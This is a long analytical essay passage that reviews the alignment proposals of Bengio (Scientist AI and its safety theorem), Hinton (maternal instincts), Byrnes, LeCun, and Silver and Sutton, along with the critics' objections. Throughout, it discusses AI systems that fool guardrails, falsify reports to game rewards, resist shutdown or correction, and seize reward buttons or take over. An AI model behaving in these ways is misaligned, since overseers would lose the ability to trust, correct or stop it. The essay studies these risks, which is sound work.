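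The objection is too strong as stated. A system that never runs an experiment can still read the results of millions run by other people, and Bengio's plan includes such data. Gwern's narrower point, that a system which chooses its own experiments should learn faster, still stands. The same critic liked the short-term plan for a guardrail but thought the larger plan could not work, for reasons that others in AI safety had surely already tried to tell Bengio.

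None of these people had the full argument. Wiblin asked Bengio why AI companies were not investing in Scientist AI if, as Bengio believed, it might be more capable than their own systems. Bengio blamed competitive pressure, but he also doubted that the companies understood the design, and added "to their credit, I haven't put out the math yet". Forum critics could not have seen the math either.

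### How the 2026 design works

Two months later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In the system they describe, software rewrites all the data before training as statements that are either true or false. It records measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts. Most other text becomes a record that a particular source said something on a particular date. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that favours the design, gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The system learns that the company made the claim, and must infer separately whether the product is safe.

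A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability of any statement *y* in a context *x*. Its target is

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the labelled data and P₀ stands for the probabilities before seeing any data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product has an even chance of being safe, and that the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't. The company's claim then raises the probability only from 50% to about 54%. A system that had filed the claim as a fact would put it at 100%.

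Verified facts are rare outside science and mathematics, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could account for each record. When somebody has claimed X, one of the proposed explanations must be "X is true". The Predictor therefore has to keep estimating whether people's claims are true rather than just learning to imitate what they say. Bengio thinks imitation is one way current systems pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

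He thinks the other is reward for results, which the design forbids. Training uses a fixed set of data and ignores what happens when people act on a prediction. Developers may not even choose among versions of the network by how well each one did after release, though they may add what they observe to the data for a later training run. This rule is demanding because companies normally keep the version their customers found most useful.

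The formal version of the rule, called consequence-invariance, is a kind of symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the starting assumptions, training must treat a predictor that favours one the same as its mirror image, which favours the other. In the paper's toy example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it would have to do the same for −5. But it could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, but they do not analyse how many such symmetries a realistic system would have.

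A guardrail makes the final decision on whether to release an answer. The Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't, and the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm in the two cases. If releasing an answer would raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold it. The same check can stop an AI agent's proposed action.

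This version also addresses the complaint that the system ignores its own influence, because it estimates what will happen if it releases a given prediction. Sometimes more than one prediction would come true if released. A forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that the bank is sound may keep it open. Choosing between them is still a choice about the future, but ordinary code around the Predictor makes it by explicit rules that people can inspect, and may pick the safer outcome. A cleverer agent could still fool the guardrail, since the paper leaves deliberately misleading queries for later work.

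### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The networks that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by how far their predictions are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

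The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk from the previous November, begins its argument about R with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred good moves, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Causing a difficult harm against human resistance would likewise take many coordinated errors, which hardly any predictor would make by chance. Go programs find winning strategies only because training rewards them for winning. The argument that C is small is that Scientist AI's training doesn't reward harm or any other outcome.

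The 2026 paper applies this reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Real errors are seldom independent. A predictor with one mistaken belief about what harms people could misjudge every message for the same reason, and if 1% of predictors held that belief, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues do not assume independence, and they acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training barely penalises the relevant errors. They argue that this won't happen, but have no measurement to support it. Measuring R would be very hard because random initialisation would practically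 never produce a network that predicts the world well, so nobody can collect a sample of such networks and count the dangerous ones.

The guarantee covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several such systems. It measures harm by the ideal probabilities Pₙ, so even a perfectly trained system will miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it. The paper specifies what the labelling software must do but does not provide the software, and it contains no experiments. The design calls for training from scratch. A cheaper version adapted from an existing language model could provide supporting evidence but would not have the guarantee. LawZero's summary for the public, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), acknowledges these limits and describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions.

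### Whether the system reports what it knows

The alignment community knew the remaining doubt as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report what someone watching the screen would believe. In every case people could check, this would have produced the same answers as honesty.

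Bengio's response in his November talk begins with the labels, which let someone ask the system whether X is true rather than what a person would say about X. He argued that with enough data and computing power, the system would learn to sort statements into true, false and unknown, and would be right whenever it was confident. He said it might not give an answer it could have worked out, but it would not lie. Because future harm is uncertain, developers would ask about its probability. A statement such as "the probability of this harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false given the data. If the system can't tell whether the risk is below the limit, the guardrail blocks the action.

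If this works, hidden knowledge makes the system less useful but not dangerous. But it requires "is true" to mean the same thing for a claim about manipulation or someone's intentions as it does for a theorem. A system that had learned to read "is true" as "a careful expert would consider this proven" would do just as well on all the verified facts. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of unobserved statements might drift, which is a version of this problem. He had arguments that it shouldn't but could not completely rule it out.

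The 2026 paper treats stable meaning as an assumption to be tested by experiment. It also acknowledges that ELK is "not fully resolved", because a network may have beliefs that it cannot put into words. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agent would have to either show up in the system's explanations or make coordinated errors of a kind that is rare under the theorem. Their answer to ELK therefore also depends on R and C.

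### Turning the predictor into an agent

By April 2026 Bengio no longer presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. He told Wiblin that the world was demanding agents, and that he could have communicated the idea better. An honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A program that gets this estimate for each available action and takes the best action is an agent, much like the one a LessWrong commenter had imagined in 2023. Bengio said that with modified training, the same kind of mathematics would provide the same kind of guarantee.

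He accepted Gwern's point about demand but denied that it ruins the proposal. But the June paper leaves such agents to future work, so it offers no proof for the version that companies would most want. An agent that searches through many actions for the one with the highest rating will also tend to find actions that the predictor has overrated. Errors too small to matter in a forecast could therefore matter a great deal in an agent.

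### Government money and technical review

There has been little public technical response since July 2026. *AI Safety* endorses the design, adopting Scientist AI as one part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls, but does not check the theorem. No detailed public critique of the proof is known, on the forums or elsewhere. The paper is long and difficult, and Oliver Habryka gave the same explanation for the silence that met Cohen's earlier theorem.

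Funding came faster. The Gates Foundation made a grant to Bengio's lab, LawZero, in August 2025, and Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that the lab had by then raised more than US$35 million. Some of it came from donors close to the alignment community, including Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had also funded Bengio in 2017. The community's donors backed Bengio well before the mathematics was public, whatever forum users thought of tool AI.

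The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the Canadian government had promised to support LawZero, which could not yet say how much it was asking for. On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the lab. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The money will pay for more researchers and computing in Canada, and for an office in Berlin.

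In the announcement, LawZero (2026) called the investment a sign of "strong confidence" in its technical approach. The ministers talked at least as much about sovereignty, jobs and national values as about the approach. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised it as mathematically grounded, but he also said that the system "works purely on the basis of facts", as though it already existed. But most of its training data would be records of what people have claimed, and the design's main innovation is a way of handling those claims.

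Neither the announcement nor the coverage by TVN24 and the Canadian technology site BetaKit mentions a technical review, and neither government has made one public. Officials may have commissioned one privately, and the phrase "up to" leaves room for conditions. But a public review would have been cheap. At the highest rate the Alignment Journal planned to pay its reviewers, twelve reports on the paper would have cost $24,000.

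Governments can reasonably pay for research that may fail, and Bengio argued to Wiblin that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even without a guarantee. That argument supports funding Scientist AI along with its rivals, but it does not explain why this proposal should get so much money before anyone outside the project had publicly checked its main result. The most likely explanation is Bengio's reputation. Officials who cannot follow the proof have some reason to rely on his reputation, but they could also have asked people who can follow it.

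### How well the critics examined the proposal

Forum critics kept closer to Bengio's text than many of the people who argued with Dylan Hadfield-Menell did to his. The 2023 reply quoted the blog post at length, and the longer critique went through the 2025 paper in order. The critics could not address one theorem because Bengio had not published it. The user who called the idea "tool AI" and recommended Gwern's essay did less well, because readers had to work out which part of the proposal the essay refuted.

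Several objections were specific enough that they could be proved wrong. One was that a system cannot learn causes without acting. Another was that the system ignored its own influence, and this objection was strong enough that the 2026 design addresses it. But saying that other people must already have explained to Bengio why his plan would fail gives him no specific argument to answer.

Bengio replied through talks and papers, but apparently not on LessWrong. The 2026 paper's long sections of objections and replies address hidden goals, ELK and several other worries raised on the forum, though it cites none of the posts about Scientist AI. The paper is difficult and only a few months old, but so far critics have hardly begun to weigh these replies.

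Nobody is known to have built the full system, and LawZero has done most of the work on it. Outsiders could start with a small experiment that the paper suggests, which is to train many networks from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, although finding none would not prove it.

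Forum members answered Bengio much as they had answered Karnofsky and other advocates of tools and oracles, though his name brought him a prompt and mostly warm reception. Cohen's 2020 theorem resembles the 2026 one. In both, a very cautious system is unlikely to cause a disaster if the correct theory of the world is among those it considers. Neither proof attracted much public scrutiny, but the one with Bengio's name on it preceded a commitment of up to C$300 million.

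## Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop trying to keep smarter machines submissive and instead give them something like a mother's instincts towards her child. Unlike Bengio's proposal, which came with a theorem that few people checked, Hinton's came without a theorem, a paper or a design.

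### What Hinton has said

Hinton expects any intelligent agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, whatever its other goals, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). He thinks a system much smarter than people would get around any safeguard meant to keep it subordinate, so he looked for cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He found only "a mother being controlled by her baby". According to Entrepreneur, he said he did not know how to build an AI with maternal instincts but thought it vital that researchers work on it.

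Hinton gave a fuller version that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said evolution put a huge amount of work into letting babies control their mothers. A mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she really cares about it. He had no faith in kill switches, because a smarter machine would talk the person in charge out of using one. He also thought that making a machine not want to take over was more or less independent of making it smarter, so rival countries could share methods for doing this without revealing how they made their machines smarter. He added that he had held this view for only a few months, that others had thought about it before him, and that he had not read all the literature.

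Hinton has since repeated the idea with little change. In Toronto in spring 2026, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. That October, he presented it again at a science festival in Tenerife. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color covered the presentation in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

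Hinton proposes giving AI a drive to care, predicts that a machine able to rewrite itself would keep that drive, and offers an example from nature as evidence that this can work. Each of these could be right or wrong independently of the others.

### Whose welfare, and how much freedom

Hinton told Zhao that people's values conflict, so aligning AI with them is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. But a machine that cared for everyone would face the same conflict. The EA Forum post *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI*, whose author also hoped for machines that love people as parents love children, lists conflicts between different "children" among the unsolved problems.

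The best reply is that a mother can keep two quarrelling children alive and healthy without deciding who is right. That is enough if the aim is to prevent extinction, which is Hinton's main worry, but it doesn't help when both children want something that only one can have.

Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Hungary, ran into a small version of this problem when he tried out Hinton's idea in a simulated world. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a "child" network that can do its own task for a reward or bring water to thirsty people, who must get it within two time steps. A "mother" network supervises the child at first and then leaves. With two steps left, the child can safely spend one on its own task if one person is thirsty, but not if two are, because the remaining step is enough to serve only one of them. A child whose categories tracked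 only one person approved the delay even when there were two.

A machine could also learn to care about the wrong thing. A baby's cry is only a signal of its condition, and a machine rewarded for quiet could find ways to stop the crying without helping the baby. Balogh tested something similar by giving the child a highly rewarded action that falsified the report of what had happened to the thirsty person. A child that had learned from reports chose this action at almost every step. It did 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while the reported harm was zero. A child that judged actions by the person's actual condition did only the unavoidable harm.

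Even a machine that cared about people's real condition might leave them little freedom. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference as Hinton, called his idea "the wrong way to frame it" and said nobody should have to give up their dignity. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* objected to spending humanity's entire future in "quite literal infantilisation". Another pointed out that mothers have wishes for their children that the children don't share, and that mothers shape what their children come to want.

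Hinton partly answered this in his Toronto slides, where he wrote that the machine should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Good mothers do want their children to become independent. But children eventually catch up with their mothers, and in Hinton's scenario people would never catch up with the machine, so it would go on deciding how much independence they could handle. This is a good reason not to treat his proposal as an ideal future, but a weaker reason to reject it if the alternative is extinction. One LessWrong commenter agreed that the proposal was poorly thought out but said they would feel much better about humanity's prospects if anyone knew how to carry it out.

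### Whether a machine would keep the drive

Hinton accepts that a superintelligent machine could rewrite its own code, but he argues that it would judge any change by what it cares about at the time. A machine that cares about people would keep that concern if it could see that losing it would hurt them. In Tenerife he compared this to a mother who would like to sleep when her baby cries but would not give up the instinct that wakes her.

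This is an old argument in alignment, and Steve Omohundro made a version of it in his 2008 paper. It is sound as far as it goes, but an AI would protect a defective drive for the same reason. MIRI raised this problem about assistance games, and Hinton's proposal is more exposed to it because he has given up on being able to switch the AI off.

Hinton suggests that other AI mothers could restrain one that went rogue. That could work against an occasional failure, but it would not help if all the mothers had the same defect, which is likely if they came from the same few companies and training methods.

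The argument also assumes that caring outweighs the machine's other goals. In Balogh's world, bringing clean water earns a reward of 3, and neglecting a request rates 0.2 on an acceptability scale from 0 to 1. If the machine multiplied each action's reward by its rating and considered only immediate rewards, it would neglect the person's request once its own task earned a reward of more than 15, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. Balogh instead used a veto that removes unacceptable actions before the machine compares rewards, so no reward can make it choose one.

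A machine might also lose the drive by accident as it learns. Balogh trained three networks on a second task designed to blur the difference between harmful and harmless speech. Without protection, the networks got up to 18, 6 and 4 of their 48 judgements about care wrong. When a rule shrank or rejected updates that would have made a judgement wrong, they kept all 48 correct.

These results are useful for protecting a drive from outside the machine. They don't test Hinton's prediction that the machine itself would want to keep the drive, and Balogh says he has no general result on that. He sees support for Hinton's claim that care and capability are separable, but his experiments gave the child larger rewards and more learning, and he didn't measure whether it became more capable than its mother.

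### Mothers as a precedent

Human mothers show that a more intelligent being can care deeply about a less intelligent one. They are weaker evidence that the less intelligent one is in control. A baby controls some of its mother's attention but very few of her decisions. It can get her out of bed by crying, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated. Rohin Shah used a similar comparison when he defended assistants that refuse to be switched off.

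The mother of two who wrote the LessWrong post also doubted Hinton's picture of motherhood. She described maternal instinct as powerful but temporary, and subject to health, culture and exhaustion, and warned that it can turn into domination in the name of concern. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* raised a related biological objection, that parents often learn to bond with a child over time and that scientists dispute whether maternal instinct exists. The philosopher Paul Thagard has pointed out that computers lack the chemistry behind human care, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

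Some of these objections matter less for a machine. As one commenter on the post noted, designers need not copy a mother's fatigue. If parents learn much of their attachment, that may even help Hinton's proposal, since neural networks are good at learning. Thagard's point is harder to assess, because hormones might be essential to caring or might only carry signals that a program could carry in another way. To find out which, someone would have to explain how the brain produces care, and Hinton has not tried to do this.

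One commenter offered housecats as a second precedent, since they get food and shelter from humans, who are far more intelligent, largely by exploiting the same maternal instinct. The example is good but slightly worrying, because cats do not choose how many of them there are or whether they may go outside.

### Steven Byrnes on social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, had been trying since 2019 to explain how the brain produces compassion. His theory, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains for general readers, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world almost from scratch. The steering subsystem, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth and provides the rewards that direct this learning.

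The difficulty is that the fixed part, the steering subsystem, has no concepts. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, but evolution cannot have wired in a circuit that recognises scientists. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react. They begin with simple cases and gradually connect the same reactions to learned ideas. Babies laugh at tickling, which combines a hint of danger with safety, and adults laugh at jokes that combine the two more abstractly. Similarly, a parent's inborn reaction to crying could develop into dread at a letter from the child's doctor.

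Asterisk cites studies that found an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types in the regions Byrnes assigns to steering, and that linked loneliness and mating to specific hypothalamic circuits. These findings fit Byrnes's theory but don't confirm its details. According to the essay, his framework could turn Hinton's "wacky-sounding idea" into a real, if speculative, research programme.

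Byrnes had already considered building such instincts into machines. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, part of a 2022 series, he compared a "controlled" AI system with one that has humanlike social instincts, and discussed whether the second was feasible and ethical. He rejected the idea that raising a machine in a loving family would be enough. Consistent with this, Balogh proved that if a learner's goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, it learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes its teachers label as harmful. The learner's goal or inputs must therefore depend on those outcomes before upbringing can have any effect.

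In the latest version of his paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes attributes spite to the same set of innate drives as compassion and friendship. A designer who copied the whole set would copy the spite too, and nobody yet knows whether the good parts work alone. This objection to Hinton is more useful than the complaint that mothers get tired, because neuroscientists could investigate it.

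The theory may also turn out not to apply. Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI systems to learn continuously, as brains do, and doubts that language models will do so. Asterisk concedes that if he is wrong, his account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

### Press coverage and the forums' near-silence

Reporters covered Hinton's speech within days and were still covering the idea 14 months later. Byrnes had published a series of 15 posts and a long paper by then, and had discussed social instincts on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), four months before Hinton spoke. No comparable coverage of his work in the general press is known. Reporters had good reason to prefer a Nobel laureate with a striking image, but they mostly told their readers that someone should build caring machines and rarely mentioned that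 anyone had studied how to do it.

Hinton's idea seems to have received little attention on the forums. The only known substantial discussion there is the post by the mother of two, who called herself an outsider to AI. There is also no known detailed response from a leading alignment researcher. Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment startup, shared Hinton's concern about AI's growing capabilities. Yann LeCun described the proposal as a simplified version of his own design, with submission to humans and empathy as guardrails, according to midian182's TechSpot report, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn*.

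This silence is weak evidence that researchers dismissed the idea. Many alignment researchers already wanted machines that care about people, and Hinton had told them that he did not know how to build one, so they had little to check. Ignoring him would look worse if he had published a design or if researchers had refused to help develop the idea. But the Asterisk essay tried to connect it to existing work, and someone may also have written to him privately.

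Hinton did make one specific argument, about self-modification. He had already said in Las Vegas that most AI mothers would not want to lose their instinct, but neither the forum post nor its comments addressed this. They mostly discussed whether motherhood was a good metaphor. The discussion engaged poorly with the text, although the only text at first was a few quotations from a speech.

Their objections varied in quality. One commenter argued that designers would need to get the instincts exactly right, because a caring mother is not very different from a narcissistic one, and that nobody could do this yet. That objection is specific, and evidence could prove it wrong. Another called the proposal "a failure to think the next thought", which gave Hinton nothing to answer. He apparently never replied to the forum, and his later speeches repeated the argument without addressing most of these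 objections, so the test of weighing the author's reply can't yet be applied.

Balogh recounts that when someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he said "Not really". His answer left out Byrnes, who had been working on a closely related problem for six years. Balogh has since tried the idea directly, but in a world far too simple to settle whether it would work.

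The nearest comparison from an unknown author is the EA Forum post about parental love. It proposed much the same goal, also without a method, and shows no comments. Hinton's version got at least one lively thread, so his name probably helped him a little on the forums. Byrnes was far less famous than Hinton and became known there by working out the details.

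## The designs of Yann LeCun and of David Silver and Richard Sutton

LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own design, which he had published in June 2022 in a long paper about machines that would learn much as animals do and act on built-in drives. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton published a shorter paper about agents that learn from their own experience. Both papers are mostly about making AI more capable, with a few passages on how people would control it. Steven Byrnes wrote a long reply to each. He agreed with much of what the three scientists expected AI to become, but argued that none of them knew how to make it care about people.

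### LeCun's planner and its built-in costs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, wanted machines to learn by drawing on a general understanding of the world, as a teenager does when learning to drive in about 20 hours. His design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module rates those results. A short-term memory records states and their ratings, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

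The world model leaves out details that don't matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to predict what nearby cars will do but not where each leaf on a tree will be. LeCun therefore wants a network to predict an abstract summary of the next moment instead of every pixel. He calls this method a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

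The cost module determines what the machine tries to achieve. For any state of the world *s*, the total cost is

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures the machine's immediate discomfort. TC is the critic, a network that learns from memory to predict future intrinsic costs. The actor looks for the plan with the lowest total of the two costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot is comparing two routes. The direct route has an effort cost of 3 but leaves the battery nearly empty, and the critic, which has learned what usually follows, predicts a further cost of 9. A detour past a charger has an effort cost of 5 and a predicted further cost of 1. The robot chooses the detour because its total cost is 6, compared with 12 for the direct route. It takes the first step, observes the result and plans again.

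Control in LeCun's design depends on the intrinsic cost. Engineers would write this cost and the machine could not change it by learning, so the machine's basic drives would not drift. LeCun suggested that it include pain and hunger, as well as rewards for exploring something new, interacting with humans and perceiving joy in them. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he described his goal as systems that can learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

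The design has a safety advantage because LeCun's engineers would know which module predicts, which one evaluates and how each one learns, whereas nobody can point to the part of a large language model that holds its goal. Byrnes also values this, and his own research relies on it. But the engineers would still have to work out what the goal should be. When Meta AI named parts of the design that were still undefined, it mentioned how to train the critic and build the configurator, but not what the intrinsic cost should contain.

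### Trying to write a cost for kindness

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) collected everything specific LeCun had written about the intrinsic cost and asked what code would make the machine care about people. He started with the drives unrelated to people. A robot that avoids an empty battery has a reason to charm people or find a way to recharge itself, so that nobody can withhold electricity. A robot that avoids damage has a reason to stop people from damaging it, and a curious one has a reason to look for novelty without asking permission.

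Deleting these drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and almost any ambitious goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives a machine some reason to acquire resources and stay switched on. Treating the machine well would not be enough either, because sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and kind treatment does not make them care about others.

LeCun described the kinder drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer might build them, and he said that LeCun might have meant something else. In Byrnes's version, a robot first records video of its activity. People then rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with humans, are humans nearby joyful, is the robot in their company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? A network learns to predict the combined score, with pain counting against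 it. The engineers freeze this network and put it in the intrinsic cost, so that a high score lowers the cost.

Suppose all five questions have equal weight, and the pain score is subtracted from the other four. A pleasant family dinner might get 8 for interaction, 7 for joy, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a total of 26. Byrnes imagined a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, so delirious that they keep thanking the machine. That scene could get four tens and a 1 for pain, for a total of 39, the highest possible score. An engineer could add a question about whether anyone is a prisoner, but that would exclude only this scene, and the machine would keep searching for others that score well for the wrong reasons.

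The network would also have to score scenes unlike any that people had rated. Byrnes imagined a machine that gets a good score from films of happy people, starts making its own, and finds that certain odd textures score far higher than anything real. LeCun's design would make such textures easier to find because all its modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in its plan would change the cost and adjust the plan accordingly. Researchers use much the same calculation to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network gives wrong outputs.

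The critic adds a second source of error. It has learned only from what the machine has experienced, so the machine might never try the heroin drips, just as most people never try heroin. But the critic's estimates for unfamiliar plans could be too high or too low. Suppose it badly underestimates the cost of one plan in 100,000. A machine that compares ten plans will almost never come across one of these, but a machine that compares a million will come across about ten. Since it picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost, it may well pick one of them.

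A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's abstract summary rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the first error smaller but would make the rating harder, because people would have to judge a summary they couldn't read. The summary would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed the same. This may be the best objection in the exchange, because LeCun's main safeguard is that the intrinsic cost is fixed, and that doesn't prevent drift if the meaning of its inputs gradually changes.

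Byrnes told another commenter that he was claiming both that LeCun's suggestions would almost definitely produce machines that want to kill people and that nobody had a proposal good enough to give strong reason to expect otherwise. He supported the second claim much better. The first depends on his own guess at the design of a machine nobody has built, and on how capable that machine would be.

The best defence of LeCun came from a reader who said that he treats safety as engineers treat it in cars and aircraft. They can test each component separately, then test the whole machine for years to see how the components interact. This works if the early failures are small enough to learn from. In a Twitter argument with Yudkowsky, LeCun called a "hard takeoff", in which AI very suddenly becomes far more capable than people, "utterly impossible". A respondent to *Transcript and Brief Response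 to Twitter Conversation* had some sympathy for this view but thought there was more than a 10% chance of a takeoff lasting months. Much of the disagreement about LeCun's design is about how long engineers would have to correct their mistakes.

### Rewards that users can correct

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that AI trained on human data cannot go far beyond what people already know. They wanted agents that act in the world for months or years and learn from the results. The rewards would come from measurements, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, because human judges would mark down good ideas they didn't understand.

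An agent that pursues one measurement is hard to direct, so they sketched a way to combine several. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could calculate the reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. In the simplest version, with *g* for each measurement and *w* for its weight, the reward is

*r* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + *w*₃*g*₃

The agent learns to maximize *r*, and the user's reports of satisfaction slowly change the weights. If the user reports exhaustion, steps might count for less and sleep for more. Silver and Sutton said that this could identify and correct "any misalignment", and that a little human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

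Near the end of the paper, they returned to safety and accepted that their approach would increase some risks. People would have fewer opportunities to intervene with an agent that acts alone for long periods, and an agent that doesn't think in human terms could be harder to understand. But they listed three safety benefits. The agent could notice when it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward by trial and error, for example before an agent rewarded for making paperclips used up the Earth's resources. And experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow down AI that improves itself. They added that there was "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

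The third benefit is weaker than it sounds, since much AI research takes place entirely on computers. The other two depend on the agent letting people complain and letting their complaints change its reward.

### When an agent can foresee the correction

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) began with the fitness example. An agent rewarded for steps could threaten to kill the user unless they exercised, or attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

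In a weak agent this is only a nuisance. The user finds the shaker and complains, and the designers or the learned weights change the reward. Byrnes accepts that this process works today and expects it to keep working profitably for some time. He thinks it will stop working once an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. Such an agent would hide the shaker or prevent anyone from switching it off.

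He compared the space of possible weights to a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of measurements rewards something terrible when a powerful agent pursues it, a clever method of choosing a combination will not help. Silver and Sutton could answer, as they suggest in a footnote, that the user's satisfaction is the real goal and the measurements are only a means to it. But then the agent gains by forcing or manipulating the user into reporting satisfaction.

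In Russell's assistance games, the machine has no incentive to fake feedback, because the feedback is only evidence about the hidden goal. Silver and Sutton's agent instead treats the feedback, or something fitted to it, as the goal itself. Russell's approach has the problems that MIRI identified, but it shows that better-specified answers were available when Silver and Sutton wrote.

Byrnes thinks today's chatbots usually behave decently mainly because they first learn to imitate human text, and most of the people who wrote it were reasonably kind. These agents may not behave as well, because an agent that learns by trial and error has no such examples to copy. It could learn exactly how people feel without caring, as a hunter predicts what an animal will do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he added that engineers write such an agent's reward function in code, not in ordinary language.

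An engineer could write code that asks a language model whether the user is really better off. That would be a much better judge than a step counter, but Byrnes argued that a learned judge only changes how the agent cheats. He noted in the comments that language models trained too hard against a learned score can end up repeating a single word because that output happens to score highly. That failure has been harmless so far because the output is useless, but he worried about agents competent enough to exploit such errors while still getting things done.

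One commenter saw this as a reason for optimism. Agents that fake research papers and write code that only appears to work are not very useful, so companies might have to solve the problem before their agents could become dangerous. Byrnes replied with an example in which someone tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after checking that the money is in the bank. This would produce a profitable agent without making it care about anyone, and it would work until the agent could seize the button. He thought the method would fail for alignment research, because people can't reliably tell a correct solution from a persuasive one. The commenter thought checking solutions is usually much easier than finding them. If the commenter is right, companies could use such agents to make the next ones safe.

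Byrnes noted that Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind, in their work on a method called MONA, had treated long-term strategies that humans don't understand as a hazard to prevent, while Silver and Sutton presented them as a main benefit. Byrnes agreed with Silver and Sutton that AI would probably need long-term goals to become generally intelligent, but he regretted this and had no solution of his own at the time.

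### The scientists' replies and their companies

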